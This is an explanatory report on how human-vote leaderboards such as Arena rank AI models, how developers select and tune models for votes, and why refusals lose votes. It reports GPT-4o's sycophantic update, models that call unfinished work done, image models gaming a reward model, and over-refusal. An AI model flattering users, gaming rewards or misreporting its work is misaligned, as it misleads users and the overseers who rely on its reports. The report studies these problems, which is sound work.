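Fable scores 1,338 on task completion as judged by users, slightly behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,346 and just ahead of Opus 5.5 at 1,334. Its large lead must therefore come from the other signals: praise, accepted work and reliable commands. Those are real advantages, but a buyer who only cares whether the job gets done might hesitate to pay $33.11 for a task that Opus does for $8.60.

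On the earlier overall board, which still used net improvement, GPT-6.1 Sol achieved about two-thirds of Opus 5.5's improvement at an eighth of the cost. A ranking by performance alone doesn't show this trade-off, so Arena has published costs per task since August.

### Do the leaders in chat also lead in agent work?

Arena published the Text Arena and the agent coding board on the same date, which allows a direct comparison. Seven leading models can be ranked on both, with the same reasoning settings.

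| Model and setting | Text Arena rank | Agent coding rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 1 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 2 | below 15 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | below 15 | 8 |

The rank correlation is 0. With seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.75 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The seven also aren't a random sample, because Arena gives exact coding ranks only for the top fifteen models and a few others. Adding two much weaker models, Beam 1.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, raises the correlation to about 0.53 if Argon ranks above them for coding. As with the capability tests, agreement seems to be weaker among the leading models. Arena publishes the history of its vote-based boards, so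 anyone with the full agent rankings could repeat this comparison with many more models.

OpenAI's results differ most between the two boards. Its models hold six of the top fifteen places for agent coding and none of the top fifteen in chat. Several of the six are different settings or sizes of closely related models, so they are not six independent results. But a company that chose an agent from the top fifteen in chat would not have considered any of them.

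The subject of the questions can't explain the whole difference, because Carbon also led the Text Arena on software and IT prompts but ranked seventh for agent coding. Someone who asks for a function in a chat reads a short piece of code, whereas a user who asks an agent for a working program gets the result of many decisions and reacts to whether it runs.

Two Anthropic models also rank in opposite orders on the chat and agent boards. Arena added Claude Opus 5 to the Text Arena in July, but in November it was outside the top fifteen, while the older Opus 4.7 ranked tenth. On the agent board of 13 August, at the same "high" setting, Opus 5 came first with +12.19% and Opus 4.7 eighth with +8.17%. Although the rankings are three months apart, Opus 5 seems to be a better agent than Opus 4.7 without being more popular in chat.

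### Websites and code editors

Some of Arena's other leaderboards use tasks that fall between a chat answer and a long task. In its web development arena, two models each build a website from the same request, and the user votes for one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill involved as building an appealing application that works as the user intended.

Voters in Arena's web development ranking can press the buttons on the websites that models build, so a weak model's failures are easier to see than in a text chat. The scores are consistent with this. On 19 June, Arena (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a web development score of 1,654 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B a score of 1,201, which implies that Fable would win about 93% of their battles. In November's Text Arena, the gap was 199 points, which implies only 76%.

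People who vote on websites built by AI models judge what they can see. A shop page may look perfect but store customers' passwords without encryption, or have code so tangled that the next change takes a week. A vote cast soon after the page loads can't reflect either problem.

Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected preferences from programmers as they worked. Their code editor add-on, *Copilot Arena*, offered programmers two completions of their code and recorded which one they chose. More than 11,000 choices among ten models produced a ranking that differed noticeably from existing evaluations. The researchers attributed the difference to the tasks, since programmers in an editor usually add to existing files and seldom ask self-contained questions.

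The company behind the code editor Windsurf ran a similar ranking and reported more than 40,000 votes a week. Some fast models, including Gemini 3 Flash, beat the larger "pro" models from the same companies. This result comes from a vendor, but it is plausible for people who wait for a model many times a day. It means that votes in an editor measure a different kind of helpfulness from votes in a chat window, where Scale AI's users tended to prefer the slower answer.

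### Whether satisfied users get more done

Nearly all these rankings rely on users to recognise when a model has helped them. Two experiments with programmers suggest that they often can't.

In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), more than 200 programmers solved coding tasks with help from different language models, through either autocomplete or chat. Models with better benchmark scores made the programmers more productive, though by less than the differences in scores suggested. The programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. The study used short exercises rather than agent work, and its models are now several generations old, but few experiments compare preference and performance among the same people.

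In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, which they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

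METR's trial is old evidence about the tools themselves, and METR has tried to update it. In February 2026 it reported that this had become difficult because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help. This biased the new estimates, although METR thought AI probably was speeding developers up by then. The more lasting finding is that developers who had just done the work themselves, in software they knew, were wrong about whether they had saved any time. Their estimates of the time saved differed from the measured result by almost 40 percentage points.

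METR's result doesn't prove that Agent Arena's ranking is wrong, because METR compared work with AI to work without it, whereas a ranking compares models with each other. If users overestimate every model's help by the same amount, the error disappears when Arena subtracts the average. The error remains if some models are better at seeming helpful, for instance because their progress reports sound confident or describe unfinished parts as done. *The RealHumanEval* raises a more serious concern about rankings because it did compare models.

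Tests with checked results give some support to Agent Arena's ranking. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a widely used framework for building websites, gives coding agents a fixed set of tasks and counts completed runs. In August, Claude Opus 5 completed 58 of 63 runs, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol, which came just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 52, and then Claude Opus 4.8 with 50. Four days earlier, Agent Arena had placed Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 in the same order. The order of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence that Agent Arena's ranking reflects how often models complete tasks.

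Arena is well placed to run a stronger test because it already assigns models at random. It could ask a sample of users a week later whether they had kept the file or had to redo it, or pay specialists to inspect finished work without knowing which model produced it. For users who connect an agent to their code on GitHub, Arena could check how many of the changes they accepted were still in place a month later. If the models that users praise most also produce the work that lasts, that would be evidence that the index predicts usefulness, which chat votes alone can't provide.

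## What happens when developers train and select models for votes

A high place in these rankings is valuable enough that some developers work to get one. A company can test several versions of a model on Arena and release whichever scores best. It can train the model on prompts and votes from the site to make it better at answering what Arena's users ask. It can also change the model's style, for instance by making its answers longer and more cheerful.

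A company may do all of these at once, but it matters which one raised the score. A gain from a lucky test disappears as new votes arrive, while a gain from a style that voters like lasts, whether or not that style helps anyone.

### Choosing the best of several versions

If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, it picks the luckiest version, because the scores differ only through chance in the votes. Judging by the intervals on the Text Arena, the standard error (the typical size of this chance error) is around 10 points with about 1,000 votes per version.

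The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's score should therefore be about 1.54 × 10 = 15 points too high. The excess grows slowly with the number of versions:

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

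Fifteen extra points would have lifted the tenth model into second place in the week to 18 October 2026, when IT之家 recorded 1,507 points for second and 1,494 for tenth. A company with a weaker model can also outrank a rival with a better one. If it tests ten versions that all deserve 1,500 points, it can expect to publish about 1,515, while a rival with a single version that deserves 1,510 can expect to publish 1,510.

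New votes correct this kind of error because the released version's luck in the test doesn't carry over to them. If Arena pooled 1,000 votes from the test with 3,000 later ones, the 15-point excess would shrink to about 4 points. If it counted only the later votes, the excess would disappear.

Real versions usually differ, and then the highest score partly reflects a version that voters do like better. If s is the standard deviation of the versions' true scores and e is the standard error, the winner of ten stands out from the average version by

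apparent gain = 1.54 × √(s² + e²)

and the share of this gain that will last is s² / (s² + e²). With a standard error of 10 points:

| Spread of true scores (s) | Apparent gain | Lasting part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| 30 points | 49 | 44 | 5 |

Selection therefore produces the largest gain when the versions are very different, and most of that gain then remains however many new votes come in. But the lasting gain is only in popularity. If the ten versions are equally accurate and differ in how warmly they write, the company has found the tone voters like most.

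### Private tests and Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues examined how companies used this option. They combined several sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, an interest they disclose. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles. In the version later accepted at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, they kept their central charge that a handful of companies could test many versions of a model and publish only the best result.

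"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Meta had 27 anonymous model versions on Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten in the first three months of the year, and the researchers found none from academic labs. The paper also notes that in November 2024 an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model replaced it on the 20th, and a second Gemini model took the lead back on the 21st. A company can hardly develop a new model in a week, so Google had probably been testing several in parallel.

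It's much harder to tell how many points private testing adds. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one part of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. By the formula above, the versions' scores would need a spread of roughly 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. Chance in a thousand votes can't produce either spread, so the versions would have to differ a lot in how much voters like them.

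In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and it seems to be right. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simple calculation for equally good versions gives 13, so LMArena's number is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck. The estimate leaves out what a company gains by finding a version that voters really prefer, which LMArena counts as a benefit of testing.

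Singh and colleagues also tested the live site in March 2025 by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model, Aya Vision, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, since two identical models with intervals of about 20 points either way should differ by around 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the charge, because a company that is allowed to withhold the lower score can use this noise to get a higher rank.

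The researchers then submitted two versions of the larger, 32-billion-parameter Aya Vision. Each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and both were candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so the versions probably differed in popularity, though perhaps by less than that.

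Arena has since changed some of its rules. The current ones are in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April.

| Charge | LMArena's reply in 2025 | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few favoured companies can test many private versions | Any developer may do so if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024 | Still allowed for all developers, with no fixed limit |
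| Companies can hide low scores, so published ones are too high | The excess is small and fades with new votes | Arena shares private results only with the developer, but labels a released model's score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes |
| Some companies' models appear in far more battles | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the user's experience | Public models usually have equal chances, except that new and leading ones may appear more |
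| Arena retired 205 models without notice | It would mark retired models clearly | A public list of retired models |

The "preliminary" label deals fairly well with scores that are high by luck. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised a similar label only for companies that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current rule applies regardless of how many versions a company tested, though Arena no longer specifies how many votes a model needs before the label comes off.

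Arena hasn't adopted the researchers' two main proposals, which were to publish every score, including those of abandoned versions, and to limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would let outsiders correct for selection. They need to know that a model was the best of 27 versions, for example, to estimate how much of its score is likely due to luck and subtract that amount.

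Retiring a model can distort the ranking if the mix of tasks changes. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of all four, because its score still reflected the old mix. The researchers invented the win rates, so the simulation shows only that the problem can occur. A public list of retired models makes this distortion easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

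### Access to prompts and votes

Unequal numbers of battles need not bias the scores, because Arena reweights the votes when it fits the ranking. A model that appears more often mainly gets a narrower confidence interval. The larger advantage of appearing more often is the extra data the developer receives. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data over the period and Google 19.2%.

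LMArena and the researchers give different figures for how much data goes to models that anyone can download, mostly because they define such models differently. LMArena puts the share at 40.9% and says the researchers put it at 8.8%. The paper assigns 8.9% to fully open-source models and separately counts another 29.7% for models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences are more restrictive. Together these make 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

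Companies also differ in how much of this data they can see. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model runs on somebody else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Private tests also give developers more data. When Cohere had three versions on the site instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena still gives developers the conversations from these tests, and says it does so to help them improve their models.

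### Training on Arena's data

To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. They gave each copy the same amount of training but took 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Arena battles and the rest from Cohere's own collection. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. They also tested each copy on the MMLU exam.

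| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. LMArena replied, fairly, that this isn't a gain on Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed test and no human voted. If the same win rates held among real voters, training on 70% Arena data would raise a model's Arena score by about 200 points, which is hard to believe for a live site with changing prompts. GPT-4o's judgments may also favor a style the model learned from the Arena examples. Still, rankings on ArenaHard agree closely with Arena's own, so a smaller gain in votes seems likely.

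These results don't settle whether the training made the model better. Singh and colleagues interpret the flat exam scores as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena, and the table does at least rule out a broad increase in knowledge. But MMLU is multiple choice, and practice at writing helpful answers to open questions would hardly improve scores on it. People who ask similar questions outside Arena might well prefer the 70% version, and with good reason. Testing the three copies on open questions from another source, such as a company's help desk, would be more informative than an exam.

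The researchers give some reasons to think Arena's questions are unusual. Many developers used the site and asked for puzzles and famous trick questions. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A model trained on this mix would be better prepared for Arena than for office work in which people paste in contracts.

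Some prompts also recur. On average, about 20% of the single-turn prompts that Cohere received each month between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. If 7% of next month's prompts were repeats, and practice on them raised a model's win rate on those prompts from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise from 50% to 51.4%, a gain of about 10 rating points. Memorised answers therefore can't account for a large lead, but they could change the order of closely ranked models.

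### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was already near the top of Arena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Users quickly noticed that the released model lacked the lively, emoji-filled manner of the experimental version on Arena. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reports that when LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

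LMArena blamed Meta, saying in a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clear that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had labelled the model experimental, and a spokesperson described it as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena". A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a podcast interview that Willison also quotes that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick for the top of the board, and that the released model had no such tuning.

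The case shows how much tuning for voters can change a model's rank, since the two versions were presumably built on the same base. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from charm that added nothing useful. The experimental version may have been more pleasant to talk to or explained things more fully, and Arena's corrections for formatting and tone lowered its rank without removing all of its appeal. But the fall from second place to below a group of older models is too large to be luck. The "preliminary" label would not have helped readers, because more votes for the experimental version would have confirmed that people liked it.

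The ranking misled people because they couldn't get the model they saw in it. Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. The rules still allow a company to tune a model for votes, as long as it releases that model.

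Zuckerberg argued that Meta's own products were a better guide than Arena because they show what people say they want and how they behave. The same month, OpenAI found that this kind of feedback can also mislead developers.

### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

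During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It found that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its assessment was early and covered several changes made together, including some to the model's use of memory, so the buttons' contribution is unknown.

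User reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. Its first explanation, which Willison quotes, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

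None of this feedback came from Arena, which collects votes differently. A ChatGPT user who rates an answer sees only that answer, knows which product wrote it, and may be in the middle of a personal conversation. An Arena voter usually compares two answers from unknown models. If one calls quitting a job to sell candles a brilliant plan and the other asks about savings, the voter can at least see that a model could answer without the praise. Most Arena prompts also leave less room for flattery, since someone who wants a bug fixed has no opinion for the model to endorse.

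People vote and press feedback buttons before they see the consequences of an answer, so a developer that trains on either signal will strengthen whatever pleases users at that moment. Arena's study of tone found that cheerful answers have only a small advantage after controlling for which models wrote them. But cheerfulness is different from agreement, because a model can endorse a bad plan in a neutral tone.

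Arena could directly test whether voters prefer answers that agree with the user. For prompts in which the user states an opinion, it could show voters two answers that give the same facts, only one of which sides with the user. It could then show some of the same voters an expert's verdict and ask them again, to see whether their preference changes.

### Predicting votes in under an hour

Until recently, a company needed real votes to learn how much voters would like a new version of its model. On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's score without waiting for voters. It uses a reward model, which gives each answer a single number. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes, so answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers.

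To score a new model, Arena takes prompts from recent battles, each with one of its original answers, and has the new model write a competing answer. The reward model rates both answers. Arena converts the difference between the ratings into the new model's chance of winning, much as the Bradley–Terry formula does with scores. It then adds these predicted votes to the human votes on other models and calculates the score as usual.

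To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and used it to predict the scores of models released later. The rank correlation between the predicted and live scores was above 0.98. Among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two over 90% of the time when their true scores were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15. The wide range of models probably raised the overall correlation, but the comparisons of close pairs are strong evidence on their own that the predictions are accurate.

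Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool before a full test. A company with the resources to try 27 versions with real voters could then try hundreds with a reward model and send only the best few to the site. Scoring more prompts reduces random error but doesn't correct the reward model's biases. If it overrates long introductions, it will do so on every prompt, and the shortlist will fill up with versions that write them. Human votes can then expose the mistake, unless voters also overrate long introductions.

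Arena measured AutoEval's accuracy on models that developers had presumably not trained to score well on it. A reward model can become less accurate once a developer trains against it, because the training favors answers that the reward model overrates. Arena has since seen this happen while training image models itself.

### When Arena trained on its own votes

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of Arena employees used Arena's votes to improve two text-to-image models. They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes, then used its ratings to train the open-weight model FLUX.2-dev.

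Training for predicted votes alone kept raising the reward, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then declined. Even the best version from this run was no real improvement. One AI judge preferred its pictures to the original model's in 50.7% of comparisons, and a second judge did so in only 41.7%. The same method clearly damaged the other model, Ideogram 4, which won just 27% of comparisons with the version from before the training.

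The pictures had drifted towards generic decoration and sometimes left out things the user had requested. Voters care about missing objects, but they often choose between two pictures for other reasons, so the votes contain little information about any single omission. The reward model learned which features make pictures attractive in general, and the image model learned to produce more of them.

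Ban and colleagues therefore added explicit criteria. For each of 10,000 prompts, an AI model wrote a checklist of what the picture should contain, about 18 questions on average, and another model answered the questions for each new picture. A second checklist penalised unwanted additions, but only if the prompt called for strict obedience. For a request such as a country road in an Impressionist style, the model remained free to add flowers. After putting the three measures on a common scale, the researchers added them up:

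reward = predicted preference + requested content + absence of unwanted additions

They then examined 205 of the resulting model's failures and found two recurring tricks. It put unrequested, garbled writing into pictures, and it made pictures look like photographs even when the user asked for a storybook illustration. The researchers built a detector for each, which cancels any positive preference reward when it finds the fault. For example, a picture that scores 1.5 on predicted preference and −0.5 on requested content totals 1.0 if the third term doesn't apply, so training would encourage more pictures like it. If a detector finds garbled writing, the 1.5 becomes 0 and the total drops to −0.5.

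Under the cancelling rule, a picture earns nothing extra for passing the detectors. When the researchers rewarded clean pictures instead, the extra reward gave the model another score to maximize, and the trained model won only 52.6% of comparisons with the original, against 63.5% with the cancelling rule.

The final version of FLUX.2-dev averaged the weights of a model trained with the detectors and one trained without them. It scored 1,202 on Arena's live board, 69 points above the original, which implies that it would win about 60% of battles between the two. Ideogram 4, trained without detectors, gained about 20 points. A blog summary from Arena says the training moved FLUX.2-dev to second place on the live board, but the paper lists three proprietary models with higher scores, so second place can't refer to the whole board.

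### Whether the models really improve

The image experiment suggests that votes can help as one part of training. Used alongside the checklists, a reward model trained on 10,000 votes produced an image model that beat the original in 53.7% of comparisons. This rose to 60.7% with 100,000 votes and 64.2% with the full set. The reward model evidently learned something useful from the additional votes that the checklists didn't contain. Training on the content checklist alone failed, with a win rate of 36.6%, because the pictures lost detail and style.

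Ban and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and reported the best of five saved versions, chosen on the same prompts they used for the comparison. That choice slightly favours lucky versions. The live test avoids this problem because it uses new votes. But it still measures success by votes, so it can't show that the pictures serve their purpose better, for instance that a teacher could use the diagram. Text is also harder for voters to check than pictures, so votes on text may be easier to exploit.

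In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena argued that any sizeable gain in score must come from a substantial improvement in the model. This is true when a company tests several versions and rightly releases one that voters prefer because it understands questions better. But the preference-only runs are evidence against the general claim, because they raised predicted votes without making better pictures. Live voters would probably have rejected the worst of those pictures, so human votes are harder to exploit than a reward model. Llama 4 Maverick nevertheless came second with a style that its maker chose to leave out of the released model.

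A developer can guard against this only if it knows which faults to look for. Ban and colleagues found theirs by examining failures one at a time, after the reward had gone up. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before April 2025, but it had no test for it when the update was ready, and the users who tried the model rated it well.

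## Why refusals lose votes

Voters on Arena rarely choose a refusal, a response that declines all or part of a request, when the other model has answered. A developer that wants more votes therefore has a reason to make its model refuse less.

Suppose a man asks how to read his ex-girlfriend's messages without her noticing. Model A declines and Model B lists the steps. The man also casts the vote, and he will probably choose B because A didn't help him. A's refusal protects his ex-girlfriend, but she has no part in the comparison. Most prompts involve no such conflict, because a recipe or a bug fix mainly affects the person who asked for it. But when an answer could harm somebody else, the vote measures only the benefit to the user.

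A refusal can also lose when it protects the user. The user with the tripping circuit breaker would probably vote for the clear steps over "call an electrician", even though following those steps could start a house fire.

### How often refusals win

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured the penalty for refusals in 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena battles. It excluded longer conversations, in which users may change their aim or try to talk a model out of refusing.

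Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them, which then sorted all the others with about 88% accuracy. An ethical refusal cites law, morality or safety. A technical refusal cites a limit of the model, for instance that it can't look up today's news. Pasch also counted disclaimers, which mention a concern of either kind but then answer at least part of the question. His second paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), gives the full results:

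| Kind of answer | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of battles and technical refusals 13%. Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points and a technical one by 20, even after adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and whether the opponent also refused. Voters' preference for long answers therefore doesn't explain the result, though refusals tend to be short.

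Voters seem to mind a warning much less if help follows it. Answers with ethical disclaimers won about as often as ordinary answers, though they did slightly worse than ordinary answers of the same length.

Ethical refusals may do worse than technical ones because they sound like a judgement on the user. Calling a request inappropriate implies that the user shouldn't have made it, whereas stating that a model's knowledge ends in 2023 only admits a limit. Technical refusals may also face weaker competition, because if one model can't look up today's news, the other often can't either, and the voter has no good answer to choose. Pasch found that refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

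These are comparisons of existing votes, so something other than the refusal could explain part of the gap. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) shows how large that part can be in ordinary chat logs. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal. But people who ask risky questions tend to leave early whatever the model replies. To allow for this, Kireyev compared near-identical prompts, some of which were refused and some answered because a model's replies are partly random. The gap for Koala shrank to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

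Kireyev points out that Pasch makes no causal adjustment. Arena's format removes much of the prompt's influence on who wins, because both models answer the same prompt, and a prompt that puts the voter in a bad mood can't make both lose. But Pasch's regression doesn't account for how strong the two models were.

Kireyev also found evidence outside Arena that people dislike refusals. He had 13 precise estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal cut the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of these, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from unusually persistent users, who mostly responded to a refusal by repeating or escalating the request.

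### Voters compared with other judges

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found the same dislike without looking for it. They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, and had an AI model describe each difference in words. They then used a regression to estimate how each difference relates to the vote, holding length constant. To study matters of taste, they left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

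Refusing had the largest effect of any difference the program found in Arena's data. It lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues read the examples in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that models had correctly refused toxic requests, often against an opponent that had produced unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

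Voters don't favor risky content only because they dislike refusals. Answers that avoided sexual or intimate descriptions won 14 percentage points less often, and the gap didn't change when the researchers removed every battle with an explicit refusal.

Raters in another dataset showed the opposite preference. In HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected to train assistants to be helpful and harmless, answers that went along with a violent or illegal request won 14 percentage points less often. This may be because those raters had different instructions from Arena's voters. They also had less use for the answers. Someone paid to compare two replies about reading an ex-girlfriend's messages doesn't want to read the messages, and can more easily consider how she would be affected.

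AI judges don't need the answers either. Pasch had GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B judge the same battles, and both treated ethical refusals more kindly than the users did. He compares a win rate of 31% from GPT-4o with 8% from users, but this overstates the difference, because GPT-4o calls far fewer ties. Leaving out the ties gives a fairer comparison:

| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Technical refusals won |
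|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |

Users and AI judges differ mainly on ethical refusals, which users rate lower. Pasch suspects that the AI judges learned to favor such refusals in safety training, though he didn't test this, and he takes no position on which side is right. A developer who trains a model on GPT-4o's verdicts would discourage ethical refusals less than one who trains on votes. AutoEval, Arena's tool for predicting votes, learned from users' votes, so it presumably penalizes ethical refusals too.

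### How many points refusals cost

Suppose a model would win half its battles if it never refused. It refuses 2% of prompts and wins 10% of those battles. Its overall win rate is then

0.98 × 50% + 0.02 × 10% = 49.2%

which puts it about 6 rating points lower. The loss grows almost in proportion to the refusal rate. It is smaller if we use Pasch's results and count ties as half a win, as Arena does, because ethical refusals then earn 8% + 41% / 2 = 28.5%.

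| Share of prompts refused | Loss if refusals earn 10% | Loss if refusals earn 28.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 points | 1 point |
| 2% | 6 points | 3 points |
| 5% | 14 points | 7 points |
| 10% | 28 points | 15 points |
| 20% | 56 points | 30 points |

Many of the ties probably come from battles in which both models refused, leaving the voter nothing to choose between. A model that refuses therefore loses the most votes when its rivals answer. If every model declined to help a man read his ex-girlfriend's messages, none would lose votes for declining. But the first developer to relax its rules would then win those battles, so each developer has a reason to make its model refuse slightly less than the others.

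Weaker models can benefit when stronger ones refuse. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. Proprietary models gave better answers than open ones but refused more often, which let open models compete for users with risky prompts.

This effect alone would rarely reverse a clear lead. Suppose a strong model wins 55% of its battles against a weaker one when it answers, and 10% when it refuses. If it refuses 5% of prompts, its lead falls from 35 rating points to 19. It would have to refuse about 11% of prompts to lose its lead.

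Risky prompts are too rare to matter much in the overall score. In their 2024 paper, Arena's founders reported that an automatic moderation tool had flagged about 3% of requests as unsafe. A model that refused all of these and nothing else would lose between 4 and 8 points by the same arithmetic, and one that helped with every dangerous request would avoid that loss. The two models' scores would therefore differ only slightly, with the dangerous model ahead. Among the leaders, though, 8 points were worth about three places in November 2026.

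Movva and colleagues found much larger shifts when they reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

Claude probably loses less than that to refusals on Arena's full leaderboard. Reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, which moves the scores about twice as far as deleting it would. The researchers had also removed most questions about mathematics and code, which models seldom have reason to refuse, so refusals made up a larger share of what was left. The exercise shows that a small set of votes can rearrange a ranking based on conversational prompts, but not how many points Claude deserved.

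The same 1,000 votes had a large effect on training. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the right answer to only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. A model trained after Movva and colleagues reversed those votes scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss on mathematics or following instructions. A developer that trains on Arena's votes without this correction risks teaching its model to prefer unsafe answers.

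### Justified refusals and over-refusals

Voters are often right to reject a refusal. If a crime writer asks how a detective would recognise arsenic poisoning and the model declines, it withholds harmless information found in any library. Voters who reject this kind of over-refusal correctly judge that the model was unhelpful.

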